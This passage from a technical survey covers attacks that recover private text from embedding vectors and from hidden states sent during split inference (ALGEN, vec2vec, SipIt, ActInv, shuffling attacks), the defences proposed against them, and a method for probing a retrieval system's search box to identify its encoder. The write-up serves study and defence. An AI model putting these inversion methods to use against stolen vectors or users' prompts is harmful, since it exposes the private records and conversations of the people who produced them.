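E holds the attacker's own vectors for the queried texts, Ẽ the victim's true vectors for the same texts, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant, here 0.1. In the early rounds the attacker has fewer pairs than there are numbers in a vector, so EᵀE has no inverse. Adding λI makes it invertible and also keeps W from fitting the few pairs too closely. Every pair comes from a guess at the same hidden text, so W becomes accurate for texts similar to it, even if it would be inaccurate for others.

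The score for a candidate combines two kinds of evidence:

S = Z(y) + c × Z(cos)

Here y is the language model's score for the token, cos is the similarity between the candidate's translated vector and the stolen one, and Z puts both on a common scale. The weight c is the average similarity between W's predictions and the true vectors. As W improves, the attack therefore relies less on how natural the English sounds and more on the stolen vector.

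Kim and colleagues measured the results with Rouge-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Identical texts score 100. In the earlier example about Anna Keller's chemotherapy, the reordered sentence would score 80, because eight of its ten words keep their order. Unrelated English texts still score a few points because they share words such as "the" and "of".

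On 200 web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 25.6, ALGEN 13.7 and vec2text 8.3. On 200 biomedical texts, Zero2Text again scored 25.6, ALGEN 14.2 and vec2text 8.5. A stronger local encoder raised Zero2Text's scores to 29.3 on the web passages and 26.3 on the biomedical texts. At these scores, the attack recovers the topic and some phrases but rarely whole sentences. From a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for heating and ventilation systems, Zero2Text recovered the protocol's name and its use in building automation, while ALGEN produced a text about a storage unit.

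The comparison puts the older attacks at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues gave each of them 1,000 training pairs from a different kind of text, whereas vec2text normally trains on millions. An attacker who can query a commercial encoder without limit can buy those millions of vectors for tens of dollars and would recover far more with vec2text than this comparison suggests. Zero2Text suits an attacker who can make fewer queries and wants to read only a few vectors.

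Zero2Text used an average of 2,180 queries per text, compared with 3,144 for vec2text's correction loop. Most of its queries are short fragments, so the difference in tokens was larger, at 13,880 per text compared with 82,600. At OpenAI's 2023 price for ada-002, one text would cost about 0.14 cents and a million texts about $1,400. A million texts would also take more than two billion queries, which a provider could notice and stop by cutting off the attacker. ALGEN uses 28,450 tokens once to obtain its 1,000 pairs and none afterwards, so Zero2Text uses more tokens in total from the third text onwards.

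### A small set of known texts

An attacker who cannot query the encoder may still know some of the texts in a stolen database. A former customer would know their own support messages, for example, and some documents may be public. If the attacker can work out which vector belongs to each known text, the matched texts and vectors can serve as training pairs.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack of this kind. The attacker trains a surrogate encoder to imitate the victim's vectors for the known texts. Because they can query the surrogate freely, they develop an inversion attack against it and then apply that attack to the stolen vectors. Huang and colleagues used about 8,000 pairs of texts and vectors. Raelijohn and colleagues report that, on vectors from an OpenAI encoder, the attack reached a Rouge-L of 22.3 on one collection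 and 12.7 on a news collection, while a decoder trained directly on the victim's vectors reached 14.3 and 6.1. When Kim and colleagues gave the attack only 1,000 pairs from the wrong kind of text, it scored between 5 and 7, about the same as unrelated English would.

ALGEN replaced the surrogate with the least-squares map W. The attacker first chooses an encoder, here FLAN-T5's, and trains a decoder to rebuild 150,000 public texts from its vectors. This training took three hours on one GPU and did not involve the victim. The attacker then fits W in a single calculation, uses it to translate the stolen vectors, and runs the decoder on the translated vectors to reconstruct the text.

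With 1,000 known pairs, ALGEN scored a Rouge-L of 41.5 on vectors from OpenAI's ada-002, 41.3 on text-embedding-3-large and 38.3 on GTR-base. Vec2text stayed below 20 with the same pairs. ALGEN's map was accurate, since the translated vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.9 to the attacker's own vectors for the same texts. The decoder was weaker, scoring only 54.2 even on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which needed no translation. A better decoder would therefore probably improve the attack without more leaked data.

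Chen and colleagues also report that a single known pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a Rouge-L of about 10. Random vectors scored 7.1 in the same test, and the mathematics explains why the gain is so small. With one pair, EᵥᵀEᵥ has no inverse, and the standard substitute, called the pseudo-inverse, gives

e W = (e · v / ‖v‖²) × a

where e is any stolen vector, v is the victim's vector for the known text and a is the attacker's vector for it. Every stolen vector becomes a longer or shorter copy of a. The decoder learns one number about each text, roughly how similar it is to the one the attacker already knows. In the same way, 30 pairs turn every stolen vector into a mixture of 30 known ones. Rouge-L passed 20 at that point, which is a more convincing sign that the attack had begun to work.

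This also suggests why the kind of text matters. If all the known texts are web pages, their mixtures may not come close to a medical abstract. When Kim and colleagues fitted ALGEN's map on web text and tested it on biomedical writing, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the correct ones. A thief whose known texts come from the stolen database would not have this problem.

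ALGEN recovers names much less reliably than vec2text does. Chen and colleagues marked the names, places and dates in 200 texts and their reconstructions, then scored the overlap with F1, where 100 is perfect. For ada-002, the score was 34 for organisations, 16 for countries and cities, and 14 for dates. The attack can also work across languages. An English decoder turned the vector of a French phrase meaning "an organic compound that contains only carbon" into "a chemical compound composed of carbon", which would be more useful than the original to an attacker who reads only English.

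### Nothing but the vectors: vec2vec

Vec2vec (Jha et al., NeurIPS 2025) also removes the need for known pairs of texts and vectors. The attacker has a set of vectors from an unknown encoder and knows only that they represent text in, say, English. The attacker embeds other texts with their own encoder, and vec2vec learns to translate between the two embedding spaces even though no text appears in both sets.

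The method relies on the idea that encoders trained for the same purpose end up with nearly the same arrangement of meanings, whatever their design. Jha and colleagues call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after an earlier conjecture that the internal representations of large models converge as the models grow. Vec2vec tries to learn that common arrangement as a shared latent space, an intermediate set of coordinates that belongs to neither encoder. A small network A₁ moves the victim's vector x into this space, a network T that both encoders share processes it, and another network B₂ moves it out into the attacker's space:

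F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

A matching translator F₂ goes the other way. Without pairs, no correct answer is available to train them on, so vec2vec combines several indirect tests, called losses:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks that try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translators learn to fool them. Other networks do the same in the shared space, where vectors from the two encoders should be indistinguishable.
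- The reconstruction loss penalises any change to a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space: ‖B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x‖².
- The cycle-consistency loss penalises any change to a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back: ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- A further loss keeps the similarities between pairs of vectors the same after translation.

The adversarial loss alone would not penalize a translator that swapped the vectors for invoices and recipes, as long as the translated vectors looked realistic as a whole. The other losses make such swaps harder. Removing the cycle-consistency loss, the similarity loss or the adversarial test in the shared space made the translations no better than random matches.

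For their main tests, the researchers trained each translator on a million vectors from each encoder, computed from separate 64-token passages of questions and Wikipedia text. They then translated the vectors of new texts and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the other space was the vector of the same text. The match was correct in 82% to 100% of cases for encoders with different base models. For encoders that shared a base model, the thief could often skip translation, because the closest candidate to the untranslated vector was almost always the right one.

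The attack can work with fewer stolen vectors. The researchers reduced the number of vectors from the victim's encoder but kept a million from the attacker's, which an attacker can always produce. The share of correct matches was 92% with 500,000 stolen vectors, 85% with 100,000 and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000. A small company's database may therefore be too small for this attack.

### What the translated vectors revealed

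A correct match shows that the translation is good, but a thief has no list of 8,192 candidates to choose from, so Jha and colleagues tested what a thief could learn without one.

To infer attributes, they embedded a list of labels with the attacker's encoder and picked the labels closest to each translated vector. On tweets with 19 possible topics, the closest label was correct 24% to 37% of the time when the two encoders had different base models. The method is about as accurate when one encoder embeds both the tweets and the labels, so translation reduced accuracy little.

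Hospital records were harder to attack. An attack succeeded if any of the ten closest labels, out of 2,673 disease descriptions, applied to the patient. Vec2vec succeeded for 9% to 36% of the records, against 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% when the same encoder produced the vectors for both records and descriptions. Most of the medical information was therefore in the vectors but was lost when they were translated.

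The researchers gave the translated vectors to an existing attack that uses a language model to search for matching text. They asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best pair of encoders, the answer was yes for 80% of 50 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and for 67% of 50 tweets. One email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" came back as a text about an employee complaint to the public at "NROn", and an expense report ready for approval became an upcoming expense statement. These reconstructions reveal topics and sometimes names. Because the yes-or-no question was so broad, the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often an attacker would learn a particular name or sum.

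### Where translation breaks down

Training a vec2vec translator often fails. Jha and colleagues repeated the training 15 times with different random starting values. For two related encoders, 14 of the runs reached 80% correct matches, but for unrelated encoders only 3 of 15 did. In their main results, they reported the best of several runs. They could check each run against the right answers, but a thief would have to judge a translator by its training losses or by whether the decoded text made sense. A full run took one to seven days on a GPU, and a run with the much larger Qwen3 encoder took 20 days.

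Dar (2025) calls vec2vec unstable and compute-intensive, and proposes a simpler method, *mini-vec2vec*. It groups each encoder's vectors into clusters, which should correspond to recurring themes, and matches clusters across the two encoders by comparing the similarities among clusters within each set. It uses the matched clusters to pair individual vectors roughly, computes a rotation from those pairs, and refines the rotation over many rounds. Dar repeated the main vec2vec experiment on the same pairs of encoders and reports equal or better translations from about 60,000 vectors on an ordinary processor. This supports the central claim of vec2vec and weakens the idea that the compute it requires protects anyone.

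Both methods assume that the two sets of vectors come from similar texts. Jha and colleagues tested a mismatch by applying translators trained on Wikipedia to hospital notes. For encoders with different base models, the correct match came first in 1% to 60% of cases. Someone who steals a hospital's database would instead train on the hospital's vectors, but they would also need a large collection of similar notes to embed with their own encoder, and clinical notes are much harder to obtain than Wikipedia pages.

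Encoders trained for different purposes also align poorly. CLIP, which learned from images and captions together, was the hardest case. Translations from text encoders into its space found the right match in 0% to 35% of cases, and translations out of it in 0% to 72%. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) tests another method, which rotates one set of vectors until its dense regions cover those of the other. When this rotation joined the first part of one image classifier to the last part of another, the combined model classified handwritten digits correctly 96.6% of the time, against 96.8% with a rotation fitted on 1,024 known pairs. But for CLIP and for English and French word vectors, the method often still needed some known pairs. It made better use of very few pairs than other methods, so a thief who recognises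 a handful of texts may gain more from them than ALGEN's one-pair result suggests.

### Finding out which encoder made the vectors

Keeping the encoder's name secret protects the vectors only if attackers cannot work it out, and the length of the vectors narrows the possibilities. Of the 13 open encoders that Raelijohn and colleagues studied, only one produces 2,560 numbers per text, while six produce 768.

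An embedding inference attack published in July 2026 identifies a search system's encoder without access to any vectors. The attacker enters a question in the ordinary search box of a system that uses public documents, notes which three or five documents come back, and runs the same search on their own computer with each candidate encoder. The attacker rules out any candidate that returns a different set and continues until one remains.

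The researchers generated 7,433 questions, one per document. When the search returned three documents, 1,249 of these questions could each rule out every wrong candidate encoder, and when it returned five, 4,547 could. Odd inputs worked better. All 11 strings of random letters and all 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" singled out the right encoder. In AnythingLLM, the language model generally refused to answer random letters, but the search behind it still returned documents.

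The attack works only if the encoder is on the attacker's list, the attacker has access to the documents, and the system shows which ones it retrieved. A company can hide the retrieved passages, but then users cannot check the source of an answer. It can also return only documents above a minimum similarity. A threshold of 0.75 cut the number of questions useful to the attacker from 1,249 to 8. Search quality did not change for one encoder, but for another the share of relevant documents found fell from 97% to 39%.

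If a thief identifies the encoder, and it is free to download or open to any paying customer, the thief can train vec2text and no longer needs to translate the stolen vectors into another encoder's space. Raelijohn and colleagues write that every inversion attack they list needs either the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. They omit vec2vec, which needs neither, and describe ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, although ALGEN's formula also requires the matching texts.

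The table lists the attacks by how much access the attacker has to the victim's encoder and data, from most to least. The Rouge-L scores are all for OpenAI encoders, but the studies used different texts, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Attack | Queries to the victim's encoder | Known texts with vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 per text | None | Rouge-L 26 |
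| Transfer attack of 2024 | None | About 8,000 | Rouge-L 13 to 22 |
| ALGEN, known texts similar to the stolen ones | None | 1,000 | Rouge-L 41 |
| ALGEN, known texts of another kind | None | 1,000 | Rouge-L 14 |
| Vec2vec | None | None, but at least 50,000 stolen vectors | Some information from up to 80% of emails |

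## Prompts sent to a hosted model as hidden states

In the last two sections, the attacker had one vector per text. The operator of a hosted language model may receive a long vector for every token. This happens in split inference, where the user's device runs only the first layers and sends the server the resulting vectors, called hidden states, instead of the text.

### What crosses the network

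Large language models do not fit on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so split inference moves most of the work to other machines. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does the Server See?* that this also lets vendors keep most of the model to themselves. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) describe a variant in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* in which people pool ordinary computers. Each computer holds a few layers and passes hidden states to the next, which may belong to a stranger.

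Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built such a system for Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. A local graphics card runs the first two and last two layers, and a rented one in the cloud runs the other 28. Each token crosses the network as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 8 kilobytes. That is more than 4,000 times the space needed to identify the token.

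The last layers of the model choose the words of the answer, so whoever runs them can read it. In the simpler design that Fan and colleagues study, the server runs these layers, which leaves only the prompt to protect. Cunningham's design keeps them on the user's side, so every step of the answer needs a round trip to the cloud. On a connection with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, this system produced around nine tokens per second, which is fast enough to read along with.

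Most studies assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the model as agreed but tries to work out the prompt from the hidden states. Someone else could also obtain the hidden states, for instance from a leaked cache of the intermediate results that a server keeps for each conversation.

### The injectivity theorem

A server can be sure of recovering a prompt only if no other prompt leads to the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard models the probability of two prompts sharing a hidden state is zero.

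Their theorem covers decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, in which a token's hidden state depends on that token and the ones before it but never on later ones. It has four main conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, and each layer has at least one attention head, the component that lets a token draw on earlier ones.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Smooth functions such as GELU and tanh qualify. The function that sets every negative number to zero does not.
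- The developers draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state of the last token when a model with weights θ reads the prompt s. Then, with probability 1 over the choice of starting weights,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

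for every pair of prompts s and s′. Mathematicians call such a function injective.

The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the gap between their hidden states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every component is real-analytic, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of equaling either one.

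One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, weights that pass the last token's input vector straight through will do. If the prompts first differ earlier, an attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore give these two prompts the same hidden state with probability 0. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability that any pair shares a hidden state is also 0.

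The probability of a collision remains 0 after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Each step is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones, which can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot squash a region that has volume onto a set that has none. Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical input vectors.

### What the theorem leaves open

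Two hidden states can differ and still be too close to tell apart in practice. The theorem sets no minimum distance between them, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured how close they get. In several models, they compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as states within 0.000001 of each other. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

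Computers also round numbers, and rounding is not real-analytic. The researchers repeated the test with weights rounded to 8 and 4 bits and again found no collisions. They did not round the hidden states, which a device might do before sending them.

If the device adds random noise, the hidden state no longer depends on the prompt alone and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem also has limited relevance to the embeddings in the last two sections. It covers the last token's vector from a decoder-only model, which some newer encoders use as their embedding. It does not cover averages over all tokens, or encoders such as BERT, where each token's vector also depends on later tokens. Even when only one prompt fits a vector, an attacker still needs a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for doing so from the last vector alone to future work. Their attack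 needs the hidden states of all the tokens, which split inference sends.

### SipIt: testing one token at a time

That attack, SipIt, works because each hidden state in a decoder-only model depends only on the current token and the ones before it. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so an attacker who has the weights can run every token in the vocabulary through the client's layers and see which one produces the observed vector. Once the first token is known, the attacker can find the second the same way, and so on to the end of the prompt.

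For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most

100 × 50,000 = 5,000,000 tests.

Guessing whole prompts would mean choosing among 50,000¹⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 470 digits.

SipIt rarely needs all 5 million tests because it uses the observed hidden state to choose which tokens to test first. It treats the unknown token's input vector as adjustable and calculates which change would bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one. It then tests the real token whose vector is nearest to the adjusted one, rules it out if it fails, and continues. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, that would be about 100 candidates per position, or 10,000 for the whole prompt.

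SipIt tolerates some error in the observed vectors. Suppose Δ is the smallest distance between the hidden states that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. If the error is smaller than Δ/2, the true token's vector is still the closest to the observed one, so SipIt finds the right token.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, including ten random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt in full, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order was just as accurate but took over an hour per prompt. On versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens, taking about two minutes per prompt on Mistral and nine on Llama.

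Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published code on GPT-2 and recovered all 100 ten-token prompts exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. They also tried a slower method of their own, which finishes adjusting the vector before it picks a token. At its most thorough setting, this method recovered 97.5% of prompts exactly. Across their tests, most errors were in common function words, and content words were recovered almost perfectly.

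They also found that after a wrong token, the mismatch between predicted and observed hidden states jumps and keeps growing until it is about ten billion times larger than in a correct reconstruction. An attacker can therefore tell which prompts were recovered exactly without seeing the originals.

### Shuffling does not hide the prompt

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes a similar token-by-token attack on schemes that shuffle hidden states before a server receives them.

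*PermLLM* (2024) is one such scheme. It uses secure multiparty computation, which lets several computers work on numbers that none of them can read. This is slow for the non-linear steps inside each layer, so PermLLM reveals the numbers to a server at those steps, but in shuffled order. Centaur does much the same. STIP shuffles the numbers in the user's input vectors and gives the server weights shuffled to match, so the server can run the whole model without unshuffling anything.

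All three schemes rely on the number of possible orders to protect the prompt. A vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096! orders, too many to try, but Thomas and colleagues found that an attacker can recover the prompt without trying them all.

If the scheme shuffles the numbers within each vector, the attacker sorts them, does the same to the vector for each candidate token, and looks for a match. For example, (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) might reach the server as (0.8, 0.3, −1.2), but both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8) when sorted. The method fails only if two candidates' vectors contain nearly the same numbers in a different order, which almost never happens.

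If the scheme shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker starts by finding the first token's vector, which is the only one that depends on a single token. They compare the vector from each possible one-token prompt with all the shuffled vectors until one matches, then set that vector aside and look for the second token among the rest. PermLLM shuffles in both ways, so the attack combines the two methods.

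Graphics processors give slightly different results from run to run, so an exact match is unlikely. The attack therefore accepts any candidate whose vector is within a small distance of the observed one. It also uses a language model to suggest likely next words, which cut the average number of candidates per position to about 100 and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), by the same group, reports tests on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, using hidden states from six layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without shuffling, the attack recovered 99.7% to 100% of the prompts perfectly. With both kinds of shuffling, it still recovered 97.6% to 99.9%. Smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

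STIP and Centaur also withhold the table of input vectors from the server, but the server can still test candidates. Many models reuse that table as their output layer, which the server has in shuffled form. For other models, the server can collect input vectors from many users' requests until it has its own table. Thomas and colleagues did not break a shuffle that can move any number to any position in any token's vector. PermLLM also uses this kind of shuffle, but only at some steps, so the attack can use the others.

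They also tested defences that blur the numbers. For Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the average Rouge-L score of the reconstructions, where 100 means identical to the original prompt. It also gives the model's score on LiveBench, a general test of ability, as a percentage of its normal score.

| Change to the model or its input | Rouge-L, no shuffling | Rouge-L, both shuffles | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
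| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 93 | 7 | 101% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 91 | 1 | 6% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 93 | 19 | 103% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 88 | 71 | 92% |

Noise alone hardly slowed the attack, even at a level that ruined the model's performance. Shuffling combined with a little noise stopped it without measurably harming performance, probably because shuffling removes cues that help an attacker overcome the noise. Thomas and colleagues do not call the combination secure, because an extended attack might still work. *Hidden No More* reports that their attack works against various defences based on shuffling and noise.

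### ActInv: recovering every position at once

The attack by Fan and colleagues, ActInv, does not go through the prompt token by token. It starts with a random input vector for every position and runs them all through the client's layers. It then adjusts all the vectors together, over 2,000 rounds, until the result points in nearly the same direction as the observed hidden states:

Ĥ₀ = argmin dist(F(H₀), H)

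Here F is the client's layers, H is the hidden states the server received, and H₀ is the guessed input vectors. Finally, ActInv replaces each guessed vector with the nearest real token.

The attack requires white-box access, including the weights of the client's layers. This is realistic because the company that hosts the model usually built it or downloaded it from a public site.

Fan and colleagues tested ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, running the first five layers on the client. They used 805 general questions from AlpacaEval, averaging 36 tokens, and 7,321 records of patient-doctor conversations from iCliniq, averaging 112 tokens. The table shows the share of prompt tokens that ActInv recovered.

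| Model | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Falcon3-1B | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Longer prompts and medical vocabulary gave no protection, and larger models tended to leak slightly more. On Qwen3-8B, ActInv took about seven minutes per general question on one consumer graphics card. SipIt was so slow that Fan and colleagues had to cut each question to a tenth of its length, about four tokens, to compare the two attacks. Both recovered more than 99% of the tokens, but ActInv took 0.8 minutes and SipIt took 4.9.

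Fan and colleagues cite the injectivity theorem, under which identical hidden states imply identical prompts, as the foundation of their attack, ActInv. But the theorem covers only prompts made of real tokens, while ActInv searches among all possible input vectors, most of which don't correspond to any token. Two such vectors could produce the same hidden states, so the evidence that ActInv works comes from its test results.

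### Which layers protect the prompt

Running more layers on the device does little to make the hidden states harder to invert if the server receives them unaltered. Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the prompts perfectly from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, and SipIt took only slightly longer on GPT-2's last layer than on its first.

Running more layers on the client does help protect the prompt when the client also damages the hidden states, because small errors have more layers in which to grow as the attacker works backwards. Fan and colleagues zeroed the half of the values in each hidden state that were closest to zero. With Qwen3-0.6B and general questions, the share of tokens recovered fell from 99% with two client layers to 86% with five and 70% with seven.

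The researchers also measured how much each component inside a layer enlarges such errors. A higher score means that the component is harder to reverse, and scores differed widely even between similar parts of different models. The first normalisation step, which rescales the numbers, scored 7.5 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.3 in Falcon3-1B. The activation functions, which supply much of a model's non-linearity, were easy to reverse in all four models. A developer can't simply remove these functions, because the model repeated meaningless characters when Fan and colleagues did so.

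### Noise and PriPert

Random noise strong enough to hide the prompt also ruined the model's answers. Fan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the hidden states from the client's last layer, and GPT-4o graded the model's answers from 0 to 4. With noise of variance 0.1, the ActInv attack still recovered 87% of the tokens in general questions to Qwen3-0.6B. At a variance of 1 it recovered only 3%, but the average grade fell from about 3.2 with very little noise to 0.5. With Falcon3-1B, noise of variance 1 ruined the answers, and the attack still recovered 68% of the tokens.

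PriPert, the defence that Fan and colleagues designed, chooses more carefully which numbers in a hidden state to change. Some changes cause a large error in the reconstructed prompt, and others of the same size cause hardly any. PriPert calculates which numbers matter most to this error, keeps a chosen share of them unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. The table compares it with the simpler method of zeroing the smallest numbers. Both methods set half of the numbers to zero, and the prompts were general questions.

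| Model | Tokens recovered, simple zeroing | Tokens recovered, PriPert | Answer grade, simple zeroing | Answer grade, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86% | 31% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Falcon3-1B | 91% | 46% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96% | 41% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

PriPert beats simple zeroing on both counts, but the attacker still gets between 31% and 46% of the tokens. The shares were higher for medical questions, perhaps because specialist terms have few close neighbours to confuse them with. Falcon3-1B's answers were poor. Qwen3-30B's grade, which covers only accuracy and completeness, was 3.8 when PriPert zeroed a tenth of the numbers, so heavier protection lowered it by about one point out of four. PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, against about one second for plain noise, and would take much longer on a phone.

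A more serious doubt is that Fan and colleagues did not test PriPert against an attacker who uses only the numbers it leaves unchanged, which are half of the total. Such an attacker could run SipIt's search and compare each candidate with those numbers alone. In Qwen3-0.6B that would be about 500 exact numbers per token, far more than it takes to tell one token from another. ActInv, one of the four attacks they did test, does not quite ignore the zeros, although they argue that it does because it compares directions. The guessed vector's numbers at the zeroed positions still affect its length and therefore the angle. Their mathematical guarantee likewise assumes that the attacker inverts the damaged hidden state as if it were genuine. Until someone runs the adapted search, PriPert's figures are best read as protection against attackers who do not know how it works.

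### Recovering the answer as well

Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) showed in *From Prompts to Responses* that the server can reconstruct both the prompt and the answer even when the user keeps the model's first and last layers. A language model processes each token of its answer before generating the next, so those tokens also pass through the first layers and reach the server as hidden states. The server also has the vectors it sends back for the user's last layers to turn into words.

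In this scenario, the server has the original model, and the user has fine-tuned the first and last layers on private data. The attack, PIDI, begins with a rough draft of each half of the conversation. It drafts the answer by running the original last layers on the vectors the server returns, since these layers are still similar enough to the user's version to produce roughly the right words. It drafts the prompt with a small model trained on 50 example texts to guess tokens from hidden states.

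PIDI then improves the draft much as ActInv would, by adjusting input vectors until they reproduce the observed hidden states. Adjusting a long text all at once is difficult, so PIDI works in short blocks, fixing each one before starting the next, and then adjusts the whole text together. Gu and colleagues report combined scores for prompts and answers between 0.80 and 0.99 across three models and three sets of texts. An earlier attack, BiSR, scored between 0.32 and 0.85.

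Their defence, ADMI, changes how the user trains the layers at each end. The training pushes the last layers away from the original model, so that the original no longer yields a good draft, and passes the hidden states through a narrow, noisy channel, which limits how much they can reveal about the prompt. Gu and colleagues report strong protection with little loss of performance, but users have to train their own layers, and people who only want to ask a chatbot a question will not do that.

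### Keeping the first layers secret

SipIt, ActInv and the attack by Thomas and colleagues all test guesses by running them through the client's layers, so they fail if the attacker does not have those layers. Cunningham's system depends on the attacker not having them. For a public model such as Mistral 7B, the user would have to alter the local layers, and Cunningham acknowledges that the protection becomes much weaker if the cloud provider can get copies of them.

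In Cunningham's tests, an attacker recovered about 59% of tokens when the user kept two layers at each end, and about 35% when the user kept eight. The extra layers barely slowed the system, but they need more memory on the user's machine. Recovering one token in three would still reveal the subject of many prompts.

PIDI shows that altering the layers enough to stop an attack is difficult, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so little that an attacker can still use the original layers. A vendor who supplies both halves of the model has the client's layers anyway. Secret layers can help an organisation that trains its own and keeps them off the server, but few users of a commercial chatbot do this.

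### Splitting the tokens among several servers

*Cascade*, a post by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, proposes a different remedy, which is to divide the tokens among several servers so that none of them holds a complete set of hidden states. With ten tokens and three servers, the first server might hold tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second tokens 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third tokens 5 and 6.

The first server can work out tokens 1 and 2. The next hidden state it holds belongs to token 7, which depends on five tokens it does not know. For Gemma-2-2B, with a vocabulary of 256,000, it would have to test up to

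256,000⁵ ≈ 10²⁷

combinations. At a billion tests per second, that would take about 30 billion years.

Most of the work in each layer handles each token separately, so each server can do its share alone. Attention is the exception because it combines information from different tokens. For attention, additional servers each receive partial data for two groups of tokens and return partial results, which the first servers combine into the same answer as an undivided model.

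Cascade is much faster than cryptographic methods and sends much less data. Splitting a 128-token text among eight groups required 18 machines, and BERT-Large processed it in 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. PUMA, which uses secure multiparty computation, took 74 seconds and sent 27 gigabytes between machines, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for Cascade.

The protection is weaker, though, and Thomas and colleagues claim no mathematical proof of it. A server could use a language model to fill in the missing tokens. This attack reached a Rouge-L of 70 when each server held single tokens and there were only four groups, and 19 with runs of eight tokens and twelve groups. But longer runs also reveal more text directly, because each server can read its own tokens at the start. Eight tokens in a row are about six words, enough for a full name or a diagnosis. Users must also trust that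 the servers don't pool what they hold, which is hard to check if one company rents out all of them.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation hides each number from the servers by splitting it into shares. To send the number 7, the user's device might pick 52 at random, then send 52 to one server and −45 to another. Neither share alone reveals anything useful about the 7. If both servers multiply their shares by a weight of 3, they get 156 and −135, which add up to 21, or 3 × 7. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so each share looks completely random.

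Additions and multiplications by known weights are easy in this form. The non-linear steps require the servers to exchange many messages, and every layer of a language model has such steps. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 cryptographic systems for running these models privately, including some that use homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data. The size of the largest model run with full protection rose from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024 and has not risen since, while the largest public models have passed a trillion.

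Das and colleagues estimated how long a model with 70 billion parameters would take to generate one token of an answer. Without protection, it takes tens of milliseconds.

| System | Who takes part | Published time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Estimate for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer who supplies random data | 23 to 38 seconds | About 2 minutes, plus 1.4 terabytes of data sent in advance |
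| PUMA | Three servers | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours |

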